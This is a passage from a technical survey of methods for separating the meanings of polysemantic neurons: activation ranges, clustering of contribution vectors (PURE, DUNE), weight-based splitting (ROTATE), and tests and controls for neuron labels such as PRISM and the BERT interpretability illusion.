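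*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules more directly. It steers two language models away from toxic text or from a concept such as "baby", using either a range or the more likely concept to choose which neurons to change at each step. Choosing the more likely concept worked better in all eight settings. In Gemma-3, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering and 3.5% with a method that changes every neuron. Restricting that method to neurons in the toxic range gave 3.8%, and restricting it to neurons whose values were more likely under toxic text gave 1.3%. All these results use the same limit on how much general ability the model may lose. The range rule was worse than changing every neuron in at least half of the settings.

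### Ranges of SAE features

The same method works on the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are supposed to have one meaning each. Haider and colleagues tested it on DBPedia-14 with two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. With the larger SAE, of about 65,000 features, masking ranges lowered accuracy on the other classes by 0.098 and raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with 0.175 and 6.2 for full masking. The two methods had similar effects on the target class. With the smaller SAE, masking ranges lowered accuracy on the other classes only slightly less than full masking did (0.140 compared with 0.169), but again raised perplexity far less.

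Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not strictly monosemantic. That is plausible, but a feature with a single meaning, such as founding dates, would also be active on both companies and schools. The benefit of using ranges is also inconsistent for other classes. With another SAE of the same size, masking only ranges reduced accuracy on the other DBPedia classes by 0.159, slightly more than the 0.138 reduction from full masking.

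They also measured how far apart the concepts' distributions are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separate). On DBPedia-14, the average was 0.41 for Gemma's own neurons, 0.62 for features in a smaller SAE, and 0.68 for features in a larger one. Across models and datasets, greater separation correlated with more selective erasure, and the correlation was 0.77 for methods that change only part of a neuron's activity.

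### Labels, and what one neuron can't distinguish

NeuronLens can only find ranges for concepts that someone has already labelled. Its formula also returns a range for any set of inputs, such as a random half of the news articles, so having a range for a concept doesn't show that the neuron represents it. A range that separates business from three other news topics may also include activations from recipes, legal contracts or other text outside the dataset. La Rosa and colleagues find the ranges before choosing concepts, but they still need images with annotated concepts to name the ranges.

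Some meanings activate the same neuron equally strongly. In the cat-and-car network, only neuron 2 distinguishes a cat ear from a car wheel. NeuronLens would treat the two neurons independently and would zero neuron 1 whether the object was a cat ear or a car wheel.

The choice of axes is another problem. Haider and colleagues apply their ranges to the residual stream, which has no special axes, so rotating the axes would produce different ranges. Other axes may be easier to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) were significantly more interpretable than neurons.

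A direction can also combine small differences across many neurons. Haider and colleagues compared using ranges, this time with τ = 1, to steering Llama away from a news topic along the difference between average activations. For two of the four topics, steering removed 98% of the accuracy on the target topic and lowered accuracy on the other topics by only 1% and 3%. Using ranges removed 98% and 89% of the target's accuracy and lowered accuracy on the other topics by 34% and 39%. However, steering hardly affected one of the two remaining target topics, and it raised perplexity more than using ranges did for all four.

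A further test combined the two methods by steering only the neurons whose activations were in range. This reduced the rise in perplexity by more than half for all four topics, but the damage to other topics fell for two of the four and grew for the other two.

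## Separating a neuron's meanings by the inputs that drive it

The signals a neuron receives from the previous layer can often separate two meanings that no range of activation values can, because a neuron adds up many terms and very different terms can have the same total. If a neuron fires for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, one group of neurons in the previous layer probably drives it for clocks and another group for cauliflowers. Several methods collect the model inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, identify which earlier neurons drove it on each one, and cluster the results. Each cluster is a region in this approach.

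### Contribution vectors

Suppose neuron u has weights W_u and bias b, and the previous layer's activation is q. The contribution vector is

c = W_u ⊙ q

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entry cⱼ is the amount that neuron j of the previous layer adds to neuron u. All the entries plus the bias add up to neuron u's value before any nonlinearity.

In the cat-and-car network, the third unit sums the outputs of the cat and car units. A cat ear gives it the contribution vector (0.5, 0) and a car wheel gives it (0, 0.5). With its bias of −0.4, its output is 0.1 in both cases, so no range of output values can distinguish the ear from the wheel, but the contribution vectors can because they are at right angles.

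Contribution space is the previous layer's activation space with each axis scaled by the neuron's weight for it. A weight of zero removes an axis, which usually helps because that axis has no effect on the neuron, but it can also remove the information that separates two meanings. For example, a unit that takes input from neurons 1 and 2 of the same network with weights (1, 0) outputs 0.8 for both a cat ear at (0.8, 0.6) and a car wheel at (0.8, −0.6). Both contribution vectors are (0.8, 0), so clustering can't separate the two objects, even though their full activations are far apart. The approach works only if the previous layer has already at least partly separated the meanings into different neurons.

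### From whole activations to contributions

The earliest of these methods clustered whole activations instead of contributions. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in InceptionV3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the same layer. They grouped the images by the Euclidean distance between their activations, removed outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, and averaged the activations in each remaining cluster. The average, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector, which gives a direction for one meaning of the neuron.

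Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a concept vector for each. Three other images, dominated by a net-like pattern, formed a cluster too small to keep. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after cleaning, so the two vectors describe the clearest cases.

The number of meanings found depends on a distance threshold that the user chooses. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of which include scuba divers. With a threshold between about 14 and 17, the divers get their own concept vector, and above 17 they merge with the rest. O'Mahony and colleagues took this as a hint that concepts vary continuously rather than in separate units. In a small test, eight people looked for the one image in each set that came from a different concept, and all of them found it every time.

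Whole activations reflect everything in an image, including things that don't affect the neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two such images can have quite different activations because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. PURE therefore clusters attributions to the previous layer,

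Rⱼ = qⱼ · ∂a_u/∂qⱼ

where a_u is the neuron's activation. For a ReLU neuron that is on, the derivative is the weight, so R is the contribution vector.

PURE applies k-means to the attribution vectors from the neuron's 100 strongest inputs and treats each centroid as a "virtual" neuron. To interpret the neuron on a new image, a researcher computes the image's attribution vector and finds the nearest centroid. With two clusters per neuron, PURE separated shaggy dogs from mazes, lipstick from boars, and printed letters from orcas. PURE doesn't change the network, so a virtual neuron can label an activation but has no value of its own that a researcher could change.

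To compare PURE with clustering by activation, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that drove the neuron and embedded it with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Images in the same cluster should have similar embeddings. PURE did better on this measure in all three ResNets and for every number of clusters from two to five.

The comparison uses CLIP to measure how similar images are, and that measure isn't always the right one. One neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different groups, so a method would score well for splitting this neuron even though it has only one meaning. PURE also makes mistakes when many of a neuron's top images belong to one class. For a neuron with many pictures of lacewings, an insect, it grouped those pictures tightly together and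 put everything else in the other cluster.

### Neuron embeddings in a language model

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) applies the same idea to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small. A neuron embedding is the vector that enters the MLP, multiplied entry by entry by the neuron's input weights. For each neuron, the method collects up to 100 pieces of text that each produce at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. It then measures the angles between their embeddings and repeatedly merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart to merge.

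Foote took the first 100 examples above the cutoff instead of the top 100, to include more variety. This helps with rare meanings. For one neuron, examples of the main meaning outnumbered those of a second meaning by almost 50 to 1, and someone reading a handful of examples would probably have missed the second. Another neuron, in layer 7, had six clusters, two of them about numbers of events.

Multiplying the vectors by the weights reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the weighted and unweighted distances are measured in different spaces, and stretching a few axes can make clusters tighter without making their meanings any clearer. Foote reports fewer mistakes in the weighted clusters, but only from informal inspection.

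The choice of axes is a more serious problem. The vector that enters the MLP comes from the residual stream, so rotating its axes would change the individual products but not the neuron's value. One rotation would put all of a neuron's weight on a single axis. Every embedding would then have only one nonzero entry, and all the inputs that activate the neuron would fall into one cluster. The clusters Foote found may well be meaningful, but they depend partly on axes that are largely arbitrary. Contributions from neurons whose outputs have just passed through a nonlinearity don't have this problem.

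Foote also used the distances to train an SAE on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, penalizing features whose inputs drove them in different ways. With the penalty, the average distance between a feature's inputs fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5.

### Dividing the weights

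Dividing the neuron's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights avoids that drawback. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of image classes in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They looked for neurons that mattered to two classes and averaged the contributions of each neuron's inputs over the images of each class. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages was below 0.5. Neuron 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 just met this condition, with a similarity of 0.47 between digital clocks and cauliflowers.

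They then made two copies of the neuron. The clock copy loses the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the shared connections, so they subtracted a third copy, which has only these, to avoid counting them twice. The sum of the first two copies minus the third equals the original neuron exactly. Across all the neurons they split, on images of one class, the copy for that class had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation, and the other copy had −9% or −21%.

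This method needs class labels and handles two meanings at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), short for "disentangling units with no error", removes both restrictions. It works in four steps.

First, it runs the model on a large set of images and keeps the k places where the neuron is most active. In a convolutional network, a place is a position in the image, and in an image transformer it is a token representing a small patch.

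It then computes c = W_u ⊙ q for each of these places and scales each vector to length 1 so that only its direction matters. It groups the vectors with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters, K. Each cluster's representative, r, is an average of its vectors, weighted toward those that most clearly belong and scaled to length 1.

The third step replaces the neuron with K subunits, one per cluster, and divides each of the original weights among them. For each neuron j in the previous layer, DUNE looks for the smallest group S of clusters that clearly leads the rest:

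ρ · min |r_c,ⱼ| over c in S > max |r_c,ⱼ| over c not in S

The margin ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value requires a larger lead. If such a group exists, its subunits share the weight equally and the others get zero. If not, all K subunits get an equal share. DUNE also divides the bias among the subunits, in proportion to the average share of the weights that each received.

Finally, it adds the subunits together. Their weights and biases sum to those of the original neuron, so their values sum to its value on every input.

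Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 1), the margin is 0.5, and the two clusters have representatives proportional to (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3).

| Previous neuron | Weight | Comparison | Subunit 1 | Subunit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, less than 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

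The input q = (0.45, 0.05, 0.3) is typical of the first cluster and has the contribution vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). Ignoring the bias, the original neuron's value is 1.3. The first subunit's value is 1.05 and the second's is 0.25, which add up to 1.3.

The input q = (0, 0, 2) drives the neuron entirely through the third connection and belongs to neither cluster. On q, each subunit has the value 1, nearly as high as the first subunit's value on its own typical input. The subunits' values always add up to the neuron's total, so any meaning without a cluster of its own ends up in the subunits for other meanings.

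A subunit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the subunit is a direction in that layer's activation space, not a detector for its region. DUNE uses the clusters to decide how to divide the weights, but a subunit can still be active when an input lies outside its cluster.

### Measuring coherence and prediction

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2-B/14, an image transformer trained on unlabelled images. They split the 768 output neurons of an MLP near the end of the network, each of which takes input from 3,072 neurons after a nonlinearity. However the weights are divided, the subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's output, so the model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3%. They needed other measures to test whether the subunits are meaningful, because accuracy would stay the same either way.

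Their coherence score, or C-Score, compares the 100 images that activate a subunit most. For each image i, eᵢ is the original model's activation vector at the place where the subunit peaks, scaled to length 1, and wᵢ is a weight that grows with the subunit's activation. The score is the weighted average cosine similarity over all pairs of images:

C = (‖Σ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢ²) / ((Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²)

The score is 1, or 100%, if all the vectors are identical. With equal weights, a neuron with 50 identical images of one thing and 50 identical images of another would score about 49% if the two sets' vectors were at right angles.

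SIM@1, adapted from Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test, measures how well a single concept predicts a subunit's activation across all images, including images that activate it only weakly. Bağcı and colleagues choose the best concept for each subunit on one set of images, then use a separate image model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in other images. The score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the actual activations.

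| Method on DINOv2-B/14 | C-Score (%) | SIM@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Clusters of whole activations, used as directions | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The most useful comparison is with the random division, which has as many parts as DUNE but hardly improves on the original neurons. The contribution clusters must therefore contain information about meaning. DUNE also has a higher C-Score than the best SAE variant, Matching Pursuit, whose reconstruction lowered the model's accuracy to 82.9%. On SIM@1, DUNE and the best SAE differ by about as much as results vary between runs. With a correlation of 0.34, one concept leaves most of a subunit's behaviour unexplained.

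The C-Score favours some methods. Clustering whole activations and using the centroids as directions scores 80.1%, well above DUNE, because the C-Score measures similarity in the same space where those clusters are tight. When Bağcı and colleagues used CLIP instead to compare each unit's top 30 images, DUNE scored 68.0%, Matching Pursuit 65.5% and the original neurons 59.9%, so DUNE still came first, but by much less. Three vision-language models also judged which of two sets of top images was more coherent. They chose DUNE's in 67% of comparisons, the original neurons' in 43% and semi-NMF's in 78%, though semi-NMF's reconstruction was poor.

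Results on other image models were mixed. In ConvNeXtV2, DUNE raised the C-Score from 9.9% to 32.7%, but its SIM@1 was 18.5%, almost the same as that of the original neurons. Three of the four SAEs had a SIM@1 between 27% and 33%.

When Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times on the same data, the subunits had an average similarity of 91.7%, compared with 86.9% for the most stable SAE. The test was easier for DUNE because it has no random starting point, while each SAE started from new random weights. DUNE's runs differed only because of small numerical variations in the clustering software, and the size of the resulting changes in the subunits is perhaps surprising. Repeating the procedure on different images would better test whether the subunits are properties of the model.

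The number of subunits depends on the clustering settings, so it isn't a count of a neuron's meanings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted k and the minimum cluster size to match the size of the SAEs. With k = 60,000, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons and produced about four subunits per neuron overall. With k = 400,000, it produced about eight.

### Removing an object from a caption

Unlike PURE's virtual neurons, DUNE's subunits have values that researchers can change. Bağcı and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that captions images. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object mentioned in the model's caption, they tried to remove the object from the caption without losing anything else.

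For a picture with a cake, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake and estimated how much each subunit favoured "Yes" over "No". They then changed the values of the subunits with the largest effects and had the model write a new caption. They checked whether this caption still mentioned the cake and what share of the other objects it still named.

Setting the selected subunits to zero worked best. When the selection covered 80% of the total effect in favour of "Yes", this removed the target from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. With the original neurons, a setting that removed the target from 55% of captions kept only 41% of the other objects. The closest SAE result, again from Matching Pursuit, removed the target from 53% of captions and kept 60% of the other objects.

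DUNE therefore allowed more precise changes than either alternative, but a third of the other objects still disappeared. The selection also probably included many subunits, because nearly all have a nonzero value on every image. Stronger interventions ruined the captions. When Bağcı and colleagues set subunits covering 40% of the effect to the negative of their maximum values, the target disappeared 96% of the time, but only 6% of the other objects remained.

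Even a successful removal doesn't always make the model ignore the object. In one example, the model described a train as a tractor with the same colours on a gravel path, and in another it described a pizza as a flatbread with green and red toppings. The subunits seem to affect what the model calls the object more than whether it describes one, which is reasonable because the method selects them using the object's name.

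### One neuron at a time

All these methods examine each neuron separately. Under superposition, a concept's direction involves many neurons, so DUNE may create a separate subunit for cats in each of several neurons. Nothing links these subunits, and no single one represents the whole concept. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits whose values are strongly correlated, but the rest would no longer add up to the original neurons. Foote notes that neuron embeddings can miss features that appear only when several neurons are considered together.

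Subunits are also dense, meaning that most of them are active to some degree on every input. DUNE on DINOv2-B/14 describes an activation with about 6,000 mostly nonzero numbers, whereas an SAE uses a short list of features. Subunit values can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret, since a negative value could mean that something else is present or just that the concept is absent.

This matters more in language models. Bağcı and colleagues used DUNE to split neurons in Gemma 3 270M into about 25 subunits each. They then asked another language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four of which activated the same subunit. The second model was right 20.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for whole neurons and 20% by chance. The best of the SAEs trained for the comparison scored 28.4%. But the test counted even weak activations. When the four passages had to activate the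 subunit to at least 75% of its maximum, DUNE's score rose to 38.3%, compared with 42.6% for one of the SAEs. Its subunits evidently have clearer meanings at high activations than at low ones.

Clustering only the strongest inputs contributes to this problem. A meaning that activates the neuron only weakly gets no cluster, even with k = 400,000 for DINOv2-B/14, which is roughly the top sixth of the available tokens and far more than the 100 images in PURE. A meaning with fewer than about 1,000 tokens, the minimum cluster size, gets no cluster either. Inputs that combine meanings can cause a different distortion. In the cat-and-car network, the third unit outputs 1.16 when both objects are present and only 0.1 for one alone, so its strongest inputs might all be pictures with both. These would form a single cluster halfway between the two meanings, and DUNE would not split the unit.

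### Splitting weights without inputs

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that avoids depending on the strongest inputs by using only a language model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero, which gives a heavy-tailed distribution with high kurtosis.

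ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still points in nearly the same direction as w, by minimising

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z is the list of token scores for v, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Each result, called a vocabulary channel, is supposed to capture one of the neuron's meanings.

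To test ROTATE's channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write sentences that matched the description, along with neutral ones. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones for 71% of the channels, compared with 49% for SAE features aligned with the same weights and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 46%, 34% and 17%.

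Unlike the search, this evaluation depended on data, because the descriptions came partly from text that activated the channels. ROTATE also finds only meanings that show up as groups of tokens. It would probably miss a neuron's response to a position in the text or to a grammatical role that many different words can fill, and it can't be used on an image model such as DINOv2, which has no vocabulary.

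## Checking that a region has a single meaning

Most methods for finding regions return unlabeled groups of inputs. People or language models then label each group by reading some of its inputs, but both can find a theme in almost any list. A claim that a region has a single meaning therefore needs tests that its label could fail.

### Labelling a region and testing the label

Labelling starts with a sample of the region's members, such as the 25 contexts that Shafran and colleagues took from each Gaussian region. A person or a language model reads the sample and writes a label describing their shared theme. The next step is to test the label on members that the labeller hasn't seen and on non-members, known as the contrast set. A good label fits the members but not the contrast set.

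Precision and recall show how the label fails. Precision is the share of the region's members that fit the label, and recall is the share of all inputs fitting the label that fall in the region. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used both to interpret single neurons. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron has other meanings too, or one meaning broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests a meaning narrower than the label. For example, one neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B had high precision but low recall for verbs, because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

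The same label can cover text that doesn't activate the neuron and leave out text that does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron labelled "days of the week" that did not fire on a sentence beginning with "Thursday" but fired on one about Philadelphia.

The contrast set, meaning the examples that the labelled ones are compared against, affects the result as much as the label does. A neuron for politicians looks the same as one for anything political if the contrast set contains only people who aren't politicians, and the same as one for people in general if it contains random words. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to pick out athletes in particular sports, but the hockey neuron turned out to respond to Canada.

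Rare meanings are even easier to miss. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, although more than half of its activations came from section titles. Suppose that a million words of text include 1,000 in paper titles and 1,200 in section titles, and that a neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. A test on the 1,000 paper-title words and 1,000 random other words would include only about one word from a section title, so the neuron's precision would appear to be 99.9% when it is actually 45%.

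A small random sample of a region's members can also miss a rare second meaning. If 1% of the members have a second meaning, a sample of 25 misses it 78% of the time, and it takes a sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the sample included one, a single odd example would probably look like noise. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia that responds to French text and seems to have no other meaning, but they stress that this is hard to prove because nobody can check every rare kind of text.

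One can also start from a concept and look for its region. Appapogu and colleagues scored each of 9,000 Gaussian regions by its average responsibility for examples of a concept minus its average responsibility for non-examples, then chose the region with the highest score. Concepts that cover several regions score low by this measure, since a concept spread evenly over four can't score above 0.25 in any one. The score also can't reveal a second meaning that is missing from both sets of examples.

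### Facets and unrelated meanings

A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons responds to several facets of one meaning, while a neuron that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues draw this distinction but call it subjective, because it depends on what counts as a shared meaning. Clustering doesn't show which kind a neuron is, since either kind could produce well-separated clusters.

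Whether a region appears to have a single meaning also depends on the size of the clusters. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes an SAE feature that responds to colours and sometimes materials, mostly of clothing. HDBSCAN, set to allow very small clusters, grouped the feature's inputs by how earlier parts of the model activated it. It put white clothing in one cluster and green or black boxes and bags in another, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as noise. According to the paper, a single cluster gives a clearer interpretation, but someone who saw only the small clusters could have called the feature polysemantic.

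Saying that a region has one meaning therefore makes little sense without saying how broad that meaning is. A broad label can still be tested on kinds of input that it covers but that were absent from the original sample. For example, if "cutlery" is the right label, the neuron should also fire for ladles. The label "dice or poetry" gives no basis for predicting the response to a third kind of input, which is a good reason to treat it as two meanings.

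### The interpretability illusion for BERT

A label that passes every test on one body of text can also fail on another. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had annotators look for patterns in the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron, repeating this with different collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three collections. Annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. The same problem affected directions that combine many neurons, so it isn't just a result of studying neurons individually.

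Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it partly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each collection contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The sentences farthest along a direction in one collection are therefore often close neighbours, which is why they share a theme. In another collection, the farthest sentences may lie in a different part of the space.

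For example, suppose that in a collection of questions, neuron 1 is highest around the point (3, 5), where the questions are about music. In a collection of encyclopedia sentences, it is highest around (3, −5), where the sentences are about battles. Neuron 1 looks like a music neuron in the first collection and a battle neuron in the second. Its value is about 3 in both cases, and only neuron 2 distinguishes them.

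Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a direction can represent. A global concept holds for text in general, a dataset-level concept within one collection of text, and a local concept only among nearby activations. A direction that represents a local concept can be useful for interpreting activations in that neighbourhood but meaningless elsewhere.

This is a good argument for using regions, because it implies that the meaning of a neuron's value depends on where the whole activation lies. But it also strengthens the earlier objection that almost any small cluster will seem to have a single meaning, wherever its boundaries are. A region's label can also depend on the dataset, as a neuron's can, because kinds of text missing from that dataset can fall in the same activation range or Gaussian region.

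Searching more text from the same source can also change what a neuron appears to respond to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-70M that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they searched ten billion tokens of the Pile, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 would have missed nearly all of its meanings.

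### Writing several descriptions for one neuron

Some recent systems give each neuron several descriptions and test them automatically. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) starts with 1,000 web texts spread across the top 1% when ranked by a neuron's average activation. A separate model converts the texts to embeddings, and k-means divides these into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 texts in it that activate the neuron most strongly. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

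To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The description's score is the AUROC, which is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random control text does. A score of 0.5 is chance. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 neurons or SAE features in each of four settings and compared PRISM with methods that give each neuron or feature a single description.

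| What the descriptions are for | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one is unfair, since five attempts are more likely to include one that scores well by chance. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions of other neurons. These scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as the competing method. PRISM's 0.85 is still well above that.

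Claiming that a neuron or feature has several meanings requires more than one of its descriptions to work. The table implies that when the best of the five descriptions is excluded, the other four average 0.60 for a GPT-2 XL neuron, compared with 0.49 for random descriptions treated the same way. The other four therefore contain some information, but much less than the best one. SAE features score poorly, perhaps because the score averages activations over a whole text and many SAE features are active on only a few words.

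PRISM always produces five descriptions per neuron, so it can't count a neuron's meanings. It measures how similar the descriptions are and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. In Llama, the similarity was often close to that of randomly chosen descriptions. This could mean that Llama's neurons are highly polysemantic or that the descriptions are bad, and the low average score in the table makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

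*NeuronScope* lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o reads a neuron's strongest examples, writes broad explanations, and splits them into separate conditions. HDBSCAN groups these conditions, so the clusters contain sentences about the neuron rather than activations. Each group gets one description, which the system rewrites up to five times to improve its score. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations on held-out text and the activations another model predicts from the description.

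The study covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received about five descriptions on average, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received between two and three. Rewriting raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. But the study compared the system only with a version that skips the rewriting, so the scores don't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

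The number of descriptions can also overstate the number of meanings, because the procedure can split one meaning into several. One Llama neuron has three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two. The procedure can also lose a meaning completely. For another neuron, the first broad explanation mentions words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions do.

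### Controls for a claim of one meaning

A good score on held-out inputs may have little to do with the region. Six controls would rule out the most likely alternative explanations.

| Control | Bad result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the procedure on an untrained network | Its regions get equally good labels | The themes come from the data or the network's design, not from learning |
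| Cluster the raw inputs | The same groups appear | The network may only preserve similarities that were already in the data |
| Label random groups of equal size | Labellers find themes about as often | The labellers are too generous |
| Test weakly activating members | The label no longer fits | The label describes only the strongest cases |
| Count the activations left unassigned | Most of them belong to no region | The method describes only the easy activations |
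| Use a second dataset | The theme changes | The label depends on the first dataset |

Untrained networks have been a hard test for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts matched the description. In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random weights. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

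Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, because even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. A cluster for the word "is", like the one Black and colleagues found in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, could therefore easily appear without training. Features in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers, but the label scores didn't reflect this. A cluster for spans of time in the last layers would be more surprising in an untrained network.

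Other tests distinguish trained from random networks better. In *SAEBench* (2025), training raised label scores for Pythia-1B only slightly, but simple classifiers that predict concepts from the activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. All three studies concern SAE features, but clusters and Gaussian regions get their labels in much the same way and probably have the same problem.

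Clustering the raw inputs as a control would help to explain these results. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are trained to find, and that random networks mostly preserve it, though they leave open whether this is the cause. The control matters especially for PRISM, because its clusters come from a separate model's embeddings of the text and would have recognisable themes even if the texts had been selected at random rather than by the neuron's activation.

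Giving labellers random groups of inputs measures how often they see a pattern in unrelated items. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw one in 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A stricter test would compare each region with a group of the same size, made up of a random activation and its nearest neighbours. If these groups get good labels as often as the regions do, the method's boundaries are no improvement on simply grouping nearby activations, which tend to come from similar inputs.

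PRISM provides some evidence on weak activations. When Kopf and colleagues took texts from the lowest quarter of a neuron's activations instead of the top 1%, the best description's score fell from 0.85 to 0.69, little better than the 0.65 for random descriptions. They wrote new descriptions for each range, so the drop shows that weak activations are hard to describe at all, which is a bigger problem than a label that needs adjusting. The equivalent test for a Gaussian region would sample members that fit the region poorly.

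The share of unassigned points matters most for HDBSCAN, because it can label many points as noise. If it left out 80% of activations and 90% of the rest fell in clusters with one meaning, those clusters would cover only 18% of all activations. The excluded points may still be meaningful. The grey mouse and the blue frock, for example, both fitted the colour feature's label.

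## Counting polytope boundaries between classes and along scaled activations

Polytope boundaries mark where the network changes its computation. If they are related to what the inputs in a region have in common, a path between two activations should cross more boundaries when the meaning changes along the way. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 by comparing pairs of images from the same class with pairs from different classes, and by scaling a single image's activation up or down to see where the predicted class changed.

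They had two reasons to expect a relationship. A network that stores features in overlapping directions needs thresholds between them to block interference, so boundaries should lie between features. A classifier also has to separate classes that a flat surface can't separate in the input space. ReLU layers do this by folding the space along their boundaries, so there should be more boundaries where classes meet.

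### Boundary density

Images of different classes usually produce activations that are further apart, so their spline codes would differ at more positions even if the boundaries were evenly spread. Black and colleagues therefore divide by distance:

density(x, y) = Hamming distance between the codes of x and y / ‖x − y‖

For example, suppose two dog images have activations 10 apart and codes that differ at 400 positions, while a dog image and a truck image are 15 apart and differ at 630. The second pair has 58% more differences, but its density is only 5% higher (42 differences per unit of distance compared with 40).

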